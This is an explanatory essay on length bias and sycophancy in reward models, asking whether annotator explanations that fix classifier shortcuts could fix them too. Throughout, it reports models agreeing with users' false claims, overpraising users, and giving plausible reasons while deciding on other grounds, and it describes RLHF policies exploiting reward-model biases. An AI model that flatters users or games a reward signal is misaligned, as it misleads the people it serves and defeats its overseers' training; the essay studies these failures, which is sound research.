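# How length and sycophancy biases in reward models differ from classifier shortcuts, and whether annotator explanations can fix them

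## Classifier shortcuts, reward models and the argument for transfer

A reward model scores a language model's responses to estimate how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then train chatbots to produce responses that it scores highly. Reward models tend to score long responses higher than their content justifies (length bias). They also tend to score a response higher when it agrees with or flatters the user, even at the expense of truth or sound judgement (sycophancy).

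Many researchers treat length bias and sycophancy as examples of shortcut learning, an idea from the study of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels although the labels are not meant to depend on it. One proposed remedy for classifiers is explanation supervision. Annotators give a rationale for each label, by marking the words or image regions that decided it or by writing a sentence or two, and the model trains on the rationales as well as the labels. If length bias and sycophancy are shortcuts of the same kind, the remedy might work on them too. This argument depends on several assumptions, which are easier to examine separately.

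### A classifier that reads the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to sort the birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear against water and most landbirds against land; only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A standard neural network labeled every training image correctly, along with 97.3% of comparable test images. But when the test images were split into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had learned to rely on the background, which usually matches the type of bird but not always.

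*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard general account. It defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that succeeds on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change, and it calls the feature the rule depends on a "shortcut feature". Its simplest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. A small network trained on these drawings learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it could only guess when the stars and moons were moved. The network had no way to determine from the training data which rule its designers intended, because both rules fit every example. Collecting more data in the same way does not help much either, because most new photographs of cows, for example,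 would also show them on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows the effect in image-recognition systems, which found cows in alpine pastures but missed them on a beach.

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or contradicts it. Crowd workers produced much of the training data by reading one sentence and writing three others, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often used negation to write contradictions. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one wrote that she is not taking money for them. Words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" therefore became strong signs of contradiction. A simple classifier that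 saw only the second sentence labelled 67% of one dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Length was also a cue, since the "might be true" sentences tended to be longer.

These labels were correct. The worker's sentence about the woman does contradict the original. Gururangan and colleagues note that each example is correct despite the artifacts, and that the problem is how the examples are distributed. The same is true of Waterbirds, where every waterbird is labeled "waterbird" whatever the background.

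### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data for a reward model consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. Most reward models connect scores to labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

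$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose $A$ scores 2.0 and $B$ scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that $A$ would win about 82% of comparisons with $B$. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

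Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose $A$ in the example, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator chose $B$, the loss is about 1.70, and the training step makes a much larger change to the two scores, moving them towards each other.

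A preference label records which response an annotator chose but not why, so a reward model can learn shortcuts. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and a reward model could detect only which response was longer. Its loss would be lowest if it scored the longer response higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, since $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.7. A real reward model detects far more than length, but wherever it predicts the annotators' choices imperfectly from content, a surface feature correlated with those choices can lower the loss further, and the model will learn to use it.

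The language model that developers train against the reward model is called the policy. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more probable. Formally, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

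The first term is the average score. The second penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates N responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), also simpler, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs with a loss of the same Bradley-Terry form. All of these methods favour responses with features that the reward model overrates.

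### Length bias

A reward model has length bias when it prefers longer responses by more than their content justifies. Suppose someone asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and one response is "1989" while another is "The Berlin Wall, a structure of great historical significance, fell in 1989, a year that many people still remember." The second adds nothing the person wanted, so a model that scores it higher for its extra words shows length bias.

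The last clause of that definition matters because a longer response often does contain more. To isolate length, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares the scores of two rewrites that keep a response's content but differ in length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF works "to a surprising extent" by optimising the length of responses. The dependence on length can reverse on some tasks. On mathematical problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found standard reward models whose scores fell markedly as solutions got longer.

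### Three kinds of sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses "sycophancy" for cases where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) gives a minimal example pair. A user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 asks for the answer. The first response gives 6, and the second, sycophantic response gives 5. If the reward model scores the second response higher because it matches the user's belief, it is rewarding sycophancy.

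This is sycophancy about facts, where the response can be checked against a correct answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested it with obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt contained no opinion, all but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected such claims almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Objecting after a model has answered has a similar effect. When Sharma and colleagues told assistants that their answers did not seem right, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

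Opinion matching has no such check. If a user mentions being a liberal and asks for a view on the size of government, neither view is the right answer, and the sycophancy shows in how the response changes with the user. Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model repeated users' opinions on such questions 26% more often after instruction tuning. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls this behaviour "perspective sycophancy" and measures it by asking people how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics reflect their own views.

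Flattery differs from agreement, since a response can disagree with the user and still praise them excessively. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) defines it as praise beyond what the situation warrants, which depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but it would be flattery for an engineer who did the same. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. Rates also varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraising in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of responses about chemistry.

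The divisions also appear inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over examples with a given behaviour, subtracted the average over examples without it, and added the resulting vector to the activations as the model ran. Adding the vector for agreement with false claims increased that behaviour but barely changed praise, and the reverse held for the praise vector. Agreement with true claims also had a separate vector, although the two kinds of agreement can be worded identically. A method that reduces one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave the others unchanged, and a method that discourages agreement in general will also reduce agreement with users who are right.

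### Reward-model biases as shortcuts

The NeurIPS paper *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) makes the most explicit case for treating these biases as ordinary shortcut learning. It takes the concept directly from work on image and text classifiers and applies it to verbosity, tone and sycophancy together. It divides the features of a prompt and response into two sets. The first captures what people want from a response, and the true reward depends only on that set. The second is spurious, meaning that its features merely correlate with the labels in the training data. A reward model can lower its loss by using either set. Its accuracy then drops on pairs where the spurious features no longer accompany the preferred response, much as the bird classifier's does when a waterbird appears in a forest.

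PRISM, the proposed remedy, changes the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways. It requires a larger score gap between two responses when their spurious features are similar, so that the model has to rely on other differences. It also penalises any correlation between the scores and each spurious feature within a training batch. The scores of an ordinary reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations fell to nearly zero.

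The gains in accuracy were smaller. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response, PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. On the hard level of RM-Bench, a test built around misleading style, PRISM reached 46.9%, below the 50% expected by chance, while one of its competitors reached 53.0%. The method also needs someone to list the shortcuts in advance and measure them. Ye and colleagues measured length in characters and sycophancy by having GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how much a response "agrees with or flatters the user". That rating combines agreement with flattery and does not account for whether the user was right.

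*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) also list length bias and sycophancy among the spurious correlations that reward models exploit. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites the classifier literature for the idea of shortcuts and tests for them by changing the wording, formatting or verbosity of the preferred response while trying to keep its content. If this greatly changes the score gap between the two responses, the pair gets less weight in training. For a small reward model, this reweighting raised accuracy on the hard level of RM-Bench from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 50.0%, which is chance level.

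The analogy is attractive partly because the mathematics is nearly identical. The Bradley-Terry loss is the loss of a two-way classifier that takes a pair of responses and outputs "first" or "second". Both kinds of model can also be highly accurate on familiar data and then fail on examples where the surface cue points the wrong way. Research on classifier shortcuts has already produced remedies. Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds images to 86.0% by training on whichever group had the highest loss and stopping early. However, their method requires a background label for every training image, and Ye and colleagues point out that comparable labels for the spurious features of preference data are hard to get. Rationales seem to avoid this problem. Annotators have already read both responses and chosen one, so asking them why takes comparatively little extra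 work, and nobody has to list the shortcuts beforehand.

### The argument for transfer

Explanation supervision might reduce length bias and sycophancy in reward models for the same reasons that it could reduce classifiers' reliance on backgrounds or negation words. This argument rests on four premises.

1. The shortcut says nothing about the right answer once the real evidence is known.
2. The annotator's label and explanation rest on that evidence, not on the shortcut.
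3. The trained model meets inputs that were not chosen to raise its score.
4. Training on the explanation changes what the decision depends on.

Premise 1 can be written as P(answer | evidence, shortcut) = P(answer | evidence). Anyone who can see that a bird is a duck learns nothing more from the trees behind it about whether it is a waterbird. The background helps only a model that has not extracted enough information from the bird itself. For reward models, the premise is that once a reader knows what a response contains and how good that content is, neither the response's length nor the user's agreement with it has any further bearing on which response is better. If so, a perfect remedy could remove the dependence on the shortcut without losing anything.

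Premise 2 is about annotators. In Waterbirds the label follows the species, and an annotator who had to justify it would outline the bird, so a rationale can supply information that the labels lack. In the drawings of stars and moons, the labels fit both the rule about position and the rule about shape, and the remark "it has five points" would have shown which rule was meant. For a preference pair, the premise requires that the annotator chose the response for its content and, when asked, names the content that decided the choice.

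The third premise is that the responses a reward model scores after training, like the photographs a bird classifier sees, have not been selected for the output the model gives them. A bird classifier may receive odd photographs, but nobody has searched through millions for the ones it most confidently labels as waterbirds. Its remaining errors therefore occur about as often as the photographs that cause them naturally turn up.

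Premise 4 requires that training on rationales change the model's decision. In a bird classifier the decision is the label, and in a reward model it is the score, because the policy learns to raise the score. A classifier could learn to produce excellent outlines of birds while still basing its label on the background. The rationales would then have taught it a second skill without changing how it classifies birds.

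## What explanation supervision achieved in classifiers

Researchers have trained classifiers on annotators' explanations since at least 2007, but their results are hard to compare because they measured different things. Some measured accuracy on test examples that resemble the training data. Others measured robustness, meaning accuracy on examples where the shortcut no longer predicts the right label. One can improve while the other worsens. For example, a classifier that stops using the background may do worse on typical Waterbirds images, where the background matches the bird.

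The experiments also differ in where the shortcut came from. Some shortcuts are planted, such as a coloured square that reveals the label, which lets experimenters measure how much a classifier depends on them. Natural shortcuts, such as negation words in contradictions, get into the data unintentionally and are often harder to mark or remove. Length bias and sycophancy are more like natural shortcuts than planted ones.

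### Deleting the words that annotators marked

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 1,800 film reviews whose verdicts were already known. One of the three researchers highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, between eight and nine per review on average. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without that phrase. A classifier that relies on the right evidence should be less confident of the verdict when given the copy than when given the original.

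Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Write $x$ for the words in the review, $w$ for the weights and $y$ for the verdict, which is +1 or −1. Ordinary training asks that $y\,(w\cdot x)\ge 1$. For each copy $v_j$, which lacks the $j$-th highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues added the constraint

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v_j)\ \ge\ \mu,$$

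where $\mu$ is the required drop in confidence. Training can violate either constraint at a cost. Because the score is a sum, the difference in brackets is the combined weight of the deleted words. If someone highlights "a tedious experience" in a negative review, the constraint pushes the combined weight of those three words down to $-\mu$ or below, as long as they appear nowhere else in the review.

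With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews still gave 91.7%. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything except them, so the rest of the text still mattered. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators. Three took roughly twice as long to highlight and label as to label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long.

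These results concern only accuracy. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, and the experiment did not look for shortcuts. The constraint also might not remove a shortcut, because it requires the classifier to use the marked words but doesn't prevent it from using unmarked ones. If a director's name happened to predict bad reviews, the classifier could keep giving it the same weight. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later added a statistical model of how an annotator chooses which phrases to highlight.

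### Penalising dependence on the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, aimed at shortcuts directly. Their annotations mark the parts of an input that should not affect the label. During training, they measure how strongly the classifier's output responds to those parts and penalise the response. Their measure is the input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. The full loss is

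$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of label $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The second term is the explanation penalty. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input value $d$ is marked irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so only the marked values add to the penalty. The third term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

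The main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. A small network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. When it trained on images with the squares, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Once the experimenters marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. The gain in robustness was large, but the experimenters had planted the shortcut and knew exactly where it was.

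A small number of annotations can be enough. In another experiment, two rules fitted every training image, and the network consistently learned the one about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 images, or 0.2% of the dataset, switched it to the other rule, provided that every training batch included annotated images. Setting the strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is harder. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, favors the classifier that exploits the shortcut if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal.

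The penalty can also miss a shortcut, because it measures the gradient only at the training examples. In the digit experiment, the square had a brightness of 205 for every 2 and 180 for every 3. A network's output could stay the same under slight changes around either value and still switch from 2 to 3 somewhere near 190. The gradient with respect to the square, and therefore the penalty, would be zero at every training image, even though the answer depended on the square.

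Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, narrowed this gap by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each example:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi\rVert<\epsilon}\ \big\lVert\, m\odot \nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ marks the irrelevant input values, $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and $\xi$ ranges over all changes smaller than $\epsilon$ to those values. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the method approximates it, for example by trying random changes. It made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods across two synthetic and three real-world datasets, and it worked with annotations on a fifth of the training examples. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) had already compared seven methods on four datasets and also found that methods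 that vary the irrelevant parts of an input did better than earlier approaches. It describes marking those parts in every example as laborious.

### Recent experiments with planted shortcuts

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that a combined loss can pull a network's parameters in two directions at once, so their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network trains on labels as usual. In the second, it also processes a copy of the image that shows only the explanation, and training adjusts one added layer to bring the full image's internal features closer to the copy's.

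Their hardest task was to tell indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, two birds that look nearly identical except for beak size. The explanation was a small box around the beak, and the planted shortcut was a square whose color, red or green, depended on the species. With 60 such photographs for training, a network trained only on labels scored 69.8% on photographs without squares. The gradient penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez scored 73.3%, and the two-step method 87.8%.

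Most of that gain probably has little to do with the shortcut. When Tao and Shokri trained on 60 photographs without the squares, labels alone gave 68.4% and their method gave 86.0%. The squares had barely lowered the ordinary network's score, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by directing a network trained on very little data to the relevant parts of the images.

Tao and Shokri's simple drawings of foxes and cats are a better test because the shortcut substantially lowered accuracy on them. With 1,000 drawings, planting a square lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. The network trained on explanations remained more accurate but still fell from 90.3% to 72.8%. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a network use only the right reasons.

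Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared different ways to use the same explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in a corner, a kind of background that usually appeared with the label, or a tint over the whole image. Each explanation outlined the garment. Two of their methods penalised the network when its gradients fell outside the garment or did not match its outline. Two others changed the training images, for example by showing the garment alone.

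The methods that worked on gradients raised the share of the gradient falling on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut became random, they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, while changing the training images raised it by up to 4.8. Showing the garment alone worked best against the patch and against backgrounds that closely tracked the label, because it removes both. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the garment. No method helped much when the planted shortcut was weak or absent. These figures are somewhat high because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test images.

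### Writing the reason with the label

Marked words and outlines point to part of the input, but a written explanation may not. The third mechanism, self-rationalisation, trains a language model to write an explanation, usually after the label. Suppose one sentence describes a couple playing in the tide with their son, and the other says the family is sitting down for dinner. The model should answer "contradiction" and then explain that the family cannot do both at once. The training loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, applied to both the label and the explanation.

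The hope is that parameters that help the model predict good reasons will also help it predict better labels, but the method does not guarantee this. The model produces the label before the explanation, so the label cannot depend on what the explanation says.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained over 700 models to find out. They used two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, three families of early language models, on natural language inference and multiple-choice commonsense questions. They studied shortcuts that occurred naturally in the data. For natural language inference, they searched the training data for cues that were statistically associated with a label, including single words and a high overlap between the two sentences. They then selected 333 test examples in which those cues pointed to the wrong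 answer. They also used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on overlap. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

Explanations helped most when training data were scarce. With 1,000 training examples, the larger BART model scored 73.8% on the hard examples without explanations and about two points more with them. When the experimenters shuffled the explanations so that each went with the wrong example, the score fell to about two and a half points below 73.8%. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, although the margins of error on such a small test are wide. On HANS, the same model stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

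With larger training sets, self-rationalisation made the other BART and GPT-2 models less robust on several measures. It lowered the T5 models' scores on HANS at every training set size, although the larger T5 improved on another measure. The bigger model in each family generally benefited more. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so explanations may help a current model more than they helped these.

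The type of explanation also mattered. On the common-sense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised the larger BART model's accuracy on hard examples by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and explanations that combined the two lowered it by 1.7. This could be a problem for preference data, where a reason for choosing one response often has to mention what was wrong with the other.

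### The record on natural shortcuts

Other experiments on natural shortcuts in text also gave conflicting results. Ross, Peters and Marasović cite two earlier successes with highlighted words. Stacey and colleagues (2022) trained a model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word, to follow human highlights. This improved natural language inference on both familiar and new kinds of data. Schuster and colleagues (2021) found that highlights that distinguish between similar cases improved performance on deliberately difficult tests.

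In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) found no such benefit on HANS. Their system trains two components together, one that selects the most important words and one that predicts the label. Training on human highlights raised the match between the selected words and the highlights from 0.254 to 0.792, where 1 is a perfect match, but accuracy on HANS went from 67.1% to 66.1%.

This may be because overlap is a relation between words that a person might well highlight. Someone explaining why "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer" would probably mark "judge", "thanked" and "lawyer". A classifier that uses only those words can still count how many of them the sentences share. Highlights can separate the digit from the grey square, but they do not specify which relation among the highlighted words a classifier should use.

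There is little evidence overall, and for text it comes mainly from these four studies, at least three of which used natural language inference. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites recent work in which guidance from rationales did not necessarily improve classification outside the training domain. Beyond these studies, Ghitu and colleagues report gains on three real-world datasets, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports gains on two. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the evidence limited to relatively few types of shortcut. They also cite work by Viviano and colleagues in which bringing a network's gradients closer to the right image region did not necessarily improve its results on new kinds of data. The largest recovery, from 55% back to the level for ordinary digits, involved a planted shortcut.

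### Matching the reason without deciding by it

If premise 4 is right and explanations change the basis of a decision, a classifier that learns to match human reasons more closely should make better decisions. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested this on ordinary accuracy, using models that first select words from a text and then predict the label from those words alone. The table compares models that chose words freely with models trained to choose the words people had highlighted. Match is scored from 0 to 100. For REFER, match was measured on the ordinary test set because HANS has no human highlights. The supervised version of REFER was also trained to rely on the words it selected.

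| Test | Match with human highlights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (Carton and colleagues) | 22.2 → 46.5 | 67.2% → 67.0% |
| FEVER, fact-checking (Carton and colleagues) | 22.6 → 68.4 | 88.3% → 90.7% |
| E-SNLI, natural language inference (Carton and colleagues) | 40.6 → 58.7 | 88.9% → 87.8% |
| HANS, misleading overlap (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini) | 25.4 → 79.2 | 67.1% → 66.1% |

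The match improved greatly in every row, but accuracy rose only on FEVER. Carton and colleagues traced part of the problem to how training scored the match. When they gave an ordinary classifier only the human highlights from MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the highlights contained useful information. The advantage disappeared once they dropped about 40% of the highlighted words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A training loss that penalizes both mistakes equally doesn't account for this difference.

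They therefore tried variants that put more weight on finding every highlighted word, selected whole sentences, or tagged the selected words instead of hiding the rest. The best of 72 variants reached 71.2% on MultiRC, against 68.1% for an ordinary classifier that read the whole text. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 points on E-SNLI, where it was not statistically significant. The best variants all tagged words and left the full text visible, so the classifier could ignore the tags. Carton and colleagues point out that this only weakly guarantees that the important words decide the label.

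Results from REFER are more direct evidence that a model can give the right reason but base its decision on something else. When REFER predicted the wrong label, the words it selected still matched the human highlights fairly well, at 0.70 compared with 0.80 for correct predictions. But hiding all the other words changed its confidence about three times as much as it did for correct predictions. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini concluded that the model did not rely strongly on the human reasons in these cases, even though it had found them.

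A persuasive explanation can also support a wrong decision. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained a network on the highlighted film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues and showed its explanations to crowd workers. The workers preferred its explanations for 43% of reviews and those of a similar network trained without the highlights for 20%. The network trained with highlights was 90.0% accurate and the other was 88.5% accurate, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. On reviews that both networks got wrong, the one trained with highlights tended to select sentences that supported the wrong verdict, although there were too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion.

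Even when a classifier sees only the selected words, the selection itself can reveal the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe how the component that selects words could include a full stop from positive reviews and omit it from negative ones, so that the classifier learns to treat the full stop as a sign of a positive review. They also trained a classifier on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, although a classifier trained on complete reviews could label the same fragments with only about 58% accuracy. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. None of these systems trained on human highlights, so the experiment shows a weakness of the design, not a failure of explanation supervision.

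Human highlights can also leak the label, which gives the classifier a new shortcut even though the highlights were collected to remove one. When the label was "might be true", E-SNLI's annotators were allowed to highlight words only in the second sentence. The position of the highlights is therefore a clue to the label, whatever the words mean. Carton and colleagues trained a classifier on highlighted text, and it could then label such text with nearly 100% accuracy, which they attributed mostly to leakage.

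Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. It held best where training acted directly on the model's decision, either by removing the shortcut from the input or by penalising the model when the shortcut changed its output. Training a model to produce or match an explanation gave much weaker assurance that it had stopped using the shortcut.

### Conditions for success

Explanation supervision gave its clearest gains in robustness when most of the following conditions held. Each comes with a check for reward models.

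1. The labels did not depend on the shortcut. A picture of a 7 is a 7 whatever the shade of the square in the corner. The check is whether annotators keep the same preference when only the length of a response changes, or only the opinion that the user has expressed.
2. The shortcut could be separated from the evidence. Outlining the garment removed the corner patch but not the tint. For a reward model, someone would have to be able to remove the extra length or the flattery from a response without changing what makes it good.
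3. The explanation contained enough information to determine the label and did not reveal it in some other way. One check is whether a person who sees only the marked text can recover the preference. Another is whether shuffling the explanations removes the benefit.
4. Labels alone left the model heavily dependent on the shortcut. Where they did not, explanations had little to correct, although they could still raise accuracy when data were scarce. A fair test should measure the reward model's dependence first and use as many preference pairs as developers would use in practice.
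5. Training changed the decision. When a reward model scores two responses that differ only in the shortcut, the gap between the scores should shrink.
6. The experimenters could tell when the method was working. They knew what the shortcut was and had test examples in which it pointed the wrong way. Without such examples for a reward model, developers could not tell whether a penalty was too weak or had begun to remove real differences in quality.

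## Length as a partly valid sign of quality

Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that a shortcut is irrelevant to the right answer once you know the real evidence. This is true of the grey square in the digit experiment, but only sometimes true of length. A response can be long because it repeats itself, because it contains more of what the user needs, or because the user asked for a long one. A correction that suits one of these cases can do harm in the others.

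### Padding, content and requests for detail

Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One response gives the four necessary steps, and another gives the same steps and then repeats them in different words. The user would lose nothing if someone deleted the repetition, so the extra length is irrelevant to quality and Premise 1 holds in this case.

If another response leaves out two of the four steps, the complete response is better because of the extra steps, which also make it longer. Someone who has checked both responses against the full procedure learns nothing more about their quality by counting words, so premise 1 still holds in principle. But a reward model that cannot reliably tell whether a step is missing can improve its predictions by counting words.

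Backgrounds help an imperfect bird classifier in the same way, but they are easier to remove. The Waterbirds dataset was built by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so a duck can appear in a forest without the duck itself changing. Shortening a four-step answer to the length of a two-step one requires leaving something out or finding a more compact wording.

Finally, the user may ask for a detailed explanation or for about 500 words. Length is then part of what the user wants. A reader who knew everything else about two responses would still need to know their lengths to judge which was better, so premise 1 fails.

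### When a feature counts as spurious

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that makes the test precise. Write $R(x,y)$ for the true reward, meaning how good response $y$ to prompt $x$ really is. Write $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ for a list of measurable surface features, such as length, politeness and sycophancy. The definition also needs an audit distribution $\mu$, which is the collection of prompts and responses on which someone examines the reward. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

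$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R(x,y)\ \big|\ x,\ (\phi_j(x,y))_{j\neq i}\big]\ \text{ does not depend on } \phi_i(x,y).$$

Length is spurious if, among responses to the same prompt that match on every other feature in the list, longer ones are on average neither better nor worse than shorter ones. Otherwise, length is "structurally relevant".

Whether length is relevant or spurious depends on which features are on the list. Suppose the list contains only length and politeness. Among equally polite responses about the router, the longer ones tend to include more of the steps, so they are better on average and length counts as relevant. If someone adds the number of correct steps to the list, length may become spurious, because we now compare responses with the same number of correct steps. The answer also depends on the collection of responses. If all the extra length in the collection were harmless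 padding, length would be spurious even with the shorter list.

Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard example of a partly informative feature. Length contributes to quality by making a response more comprehensive, but it also accompanies hedging, sycophancy and the extra words that models produce when they are uncertain. Under the definition, a whole feature is either relevant or not, and length will usually count as relevant. A remedy for length bias needs to separate the valid part of length from the invalid part, which the definition cannot do.

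### A hundred pairs

In an invented example, annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one response longer than the other. In 50 pairs, the longer response adds content the user needs, and annotators prefer it 40 times. In the other 50, the extra length is only repetition, and annotators prefer the longer response 25 times. Always picking the longer response therefore matches 65 of the 100 labels.

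If annotators preferred the longer response in 65 of 100 pairs, a reward model that could detect only length would minimize its loss by scoring the longer response higher by $\ln(65/35)$, or 0.62, in every pair. It would then match 65 of the labels. If developers made this model blind to length, it could only guess and would match about 50. All 15 lost matches would come from pairs in which the longer response added useful content.

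In the half where the longer response adds needed content, a correct model would score it higher by $\ln(40/10)$, or 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of being preferred. It would score both responses the same in the half where the longer one only repeats itself.

| Reward model | Score gap in favour of the longer response: needed content | Score gap: repetition | Labels matched | Average loss |
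|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Counts words | 0.62 | 0.62 | 65 | 0.65 |
| Correct | 1.39 | 0 | 65 | 0.60 |
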